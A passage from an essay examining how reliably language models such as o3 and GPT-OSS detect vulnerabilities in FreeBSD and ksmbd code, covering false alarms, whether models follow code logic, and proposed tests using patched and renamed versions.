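The explanations in the original test are somewhat better evidence than the verdicts. Most models calculated that 96 bytes remained in the buffer, which required accounting for the header fields in this function. But a model can follow that part of the code and still fail to see that a new check makes the copy safe.

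The most common argument against the fixed version was that the credential's length could be negative and so pass the check. This is wrong because FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. The declaration is in another file, so a model given only the function may not have known the type. But Fort points out that the check would work even with a signed number, because C would convert it to unsigned for this comparison, turning -1 into a huge value.

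The same argument would have been correct for the SMB Direct bug in ksmbd, where the comparison did treat a huge length as negative. A model that has learned this pattern still has to check whether it applies to the code being analyzed.

Fort acknowledges that his prompts probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities, which may have contributed to the false alarms. Three runs are too few to establish that GPT-OSS-120b is reliable. A model that cleared the fixed function only half the time would still clear it in all three runs about one time in eight.

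Fort's other test on safe code used a short Java program that looks open to SQL injection, an attack in which an outsider's input becomes part of a database command. The program puts the input in a list between two harmless words, removes the first word, and uses the second of the two remaining items. That item is the other harmless word, so the input never reaches the database. GPT-OSS-120b called the program critically vulnerable, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b correctly judged it safe. On the fixed FreeBSD function, GPT-OSS-120b had been right and GPT-OSS-20b wrong, so a model's success on one piece of safe code is weak evidence that it will judge another correctly.

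Fort reasonably concludes that the system around a model has to filter out such false alarms.

### Did o3 reason about the code?

A reader called Ryan, commenting on Heelan's post, objected to the statement that o3 had "comprehended" how several connections share objects. He argued that language models only predict which characters come next and don't understand code. He wasn't surprised that o3 had reported the logoff bug, because it resembled the Kerberos bug that Heelan was using as a test. He worried that security teams would rely on models for analysis that the models can't do.

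Heelan replied that he wasn't attributing human qualities to o3. He wrote that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that solved a similar problem. He cares whether the tool is useful, and he said it doesn't matter if 99% of its answers are nonsense if there is a way to verify them. Ryan accepted this explanation.

The claim in the reply is weaker than the post's conclusion that language models are far more like a human code auditor than a fuzzer. It also depends on having a verifier. Heelan was the verifier for the logoff bug, so he still had to do the kind of analysis that Ryan didn't want people to hand over to a model.

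o3 would produce either a careful analysis or a lucky guess by predicting text, so saying that it only predicts text doesn't settle whether it followed the logic of the code. It is easier to investigate whether o3 relied on a resemblance.

The logoff and Kerberos bugs both free `sess->user` while something can still use it, and Heelan's prompt asked specifically for use-after-free bugs. But he hadn't told o3 about the Kerberos bug, and the logoff report came from a different run than the one that found the Kerberos bug with the larger prompt. So o3 didn't simply report one bug and then look for another like it, although it may have noticed the Kerberos code without reporting it.

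o3 could also have drawn on similar bugs in its training data. The report's details count against the idea that this was all it did. A general pattern might suggest that freeing a shared object is dangerous, but it wouldn't reveal that ksmbd waits for the wrong set of connections. On the other hand, Heelan picked this report out of many false ones. Those may have contained equally specific arguments that happened to be wrong, and he doesn't analyze them. One correct argument is good evidence that the bug exists, but much weaker evidence that o3 reliably arrives at its conclusions by following the code.

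### Tests that would separate the explanations

Patched pairs, like AISLE's two versions of the FreeBSD function, show whether a model's answer changes when the bug disappears. For reasoning across functions, the history of the ksmbd Kerberos code offers a more demanding set, because Heelan's first fix solved only part of the problem:

| Version of the Kerberos code | Use-after-free in one thread | Race with a second connection |
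|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | Yes | Yes |
| After the first fix | No | Yes |
| After the second fix | No | No |

A model that follows the code should change its explanation from one version to the next. A model that flags every call to `ksmbd_free_user` might give the same warning for the first two, and one that has learned to treat pointers set to `NULL` as safe might miss the bug in the second. The logoff code could provide another pair of versions, since an older version waited for every connection that used the session. If that wait is restored, a model should no longer report the sequence of events that o3 described.

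These versions are public, so a newer model might have memorized which ones were vulnerable. A researcher could reduce this risk by renaming the functions, rearranging the files and changing the buffer sizes while keeping the bug. If a model then stopped finding the bug, it had probably relied on familiar names or memorized text. But a small drop in performance wouldn't prove much, because names also carry useful information. A human would take longer to understand ksmbd if `ksmbd_free_user` were called `f17`.

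A model can't recall a bug that is newer than its training data. Anthropic's researchers switched to such bugs in Firefox after Opus 4.6 reproduced many old ones that it might have seen in training. But a new bug can closely resemble an old one, and finding it doesn't show how the model would respond to a safe version of the code.

The strongest test would combine all three methods, with many runs on each version. Anthropic already has suitable material, because maintainers had patched 629 of its reported findings by November 2026. It could give its models the code from before and after each patch, with the names changed. Results on the vulnerable versions would overstate the models' ability, because Claude has already found those bugs once. The patched versions would be more informative, because they would show how often the models stop reporting a bug once it has been fixed.
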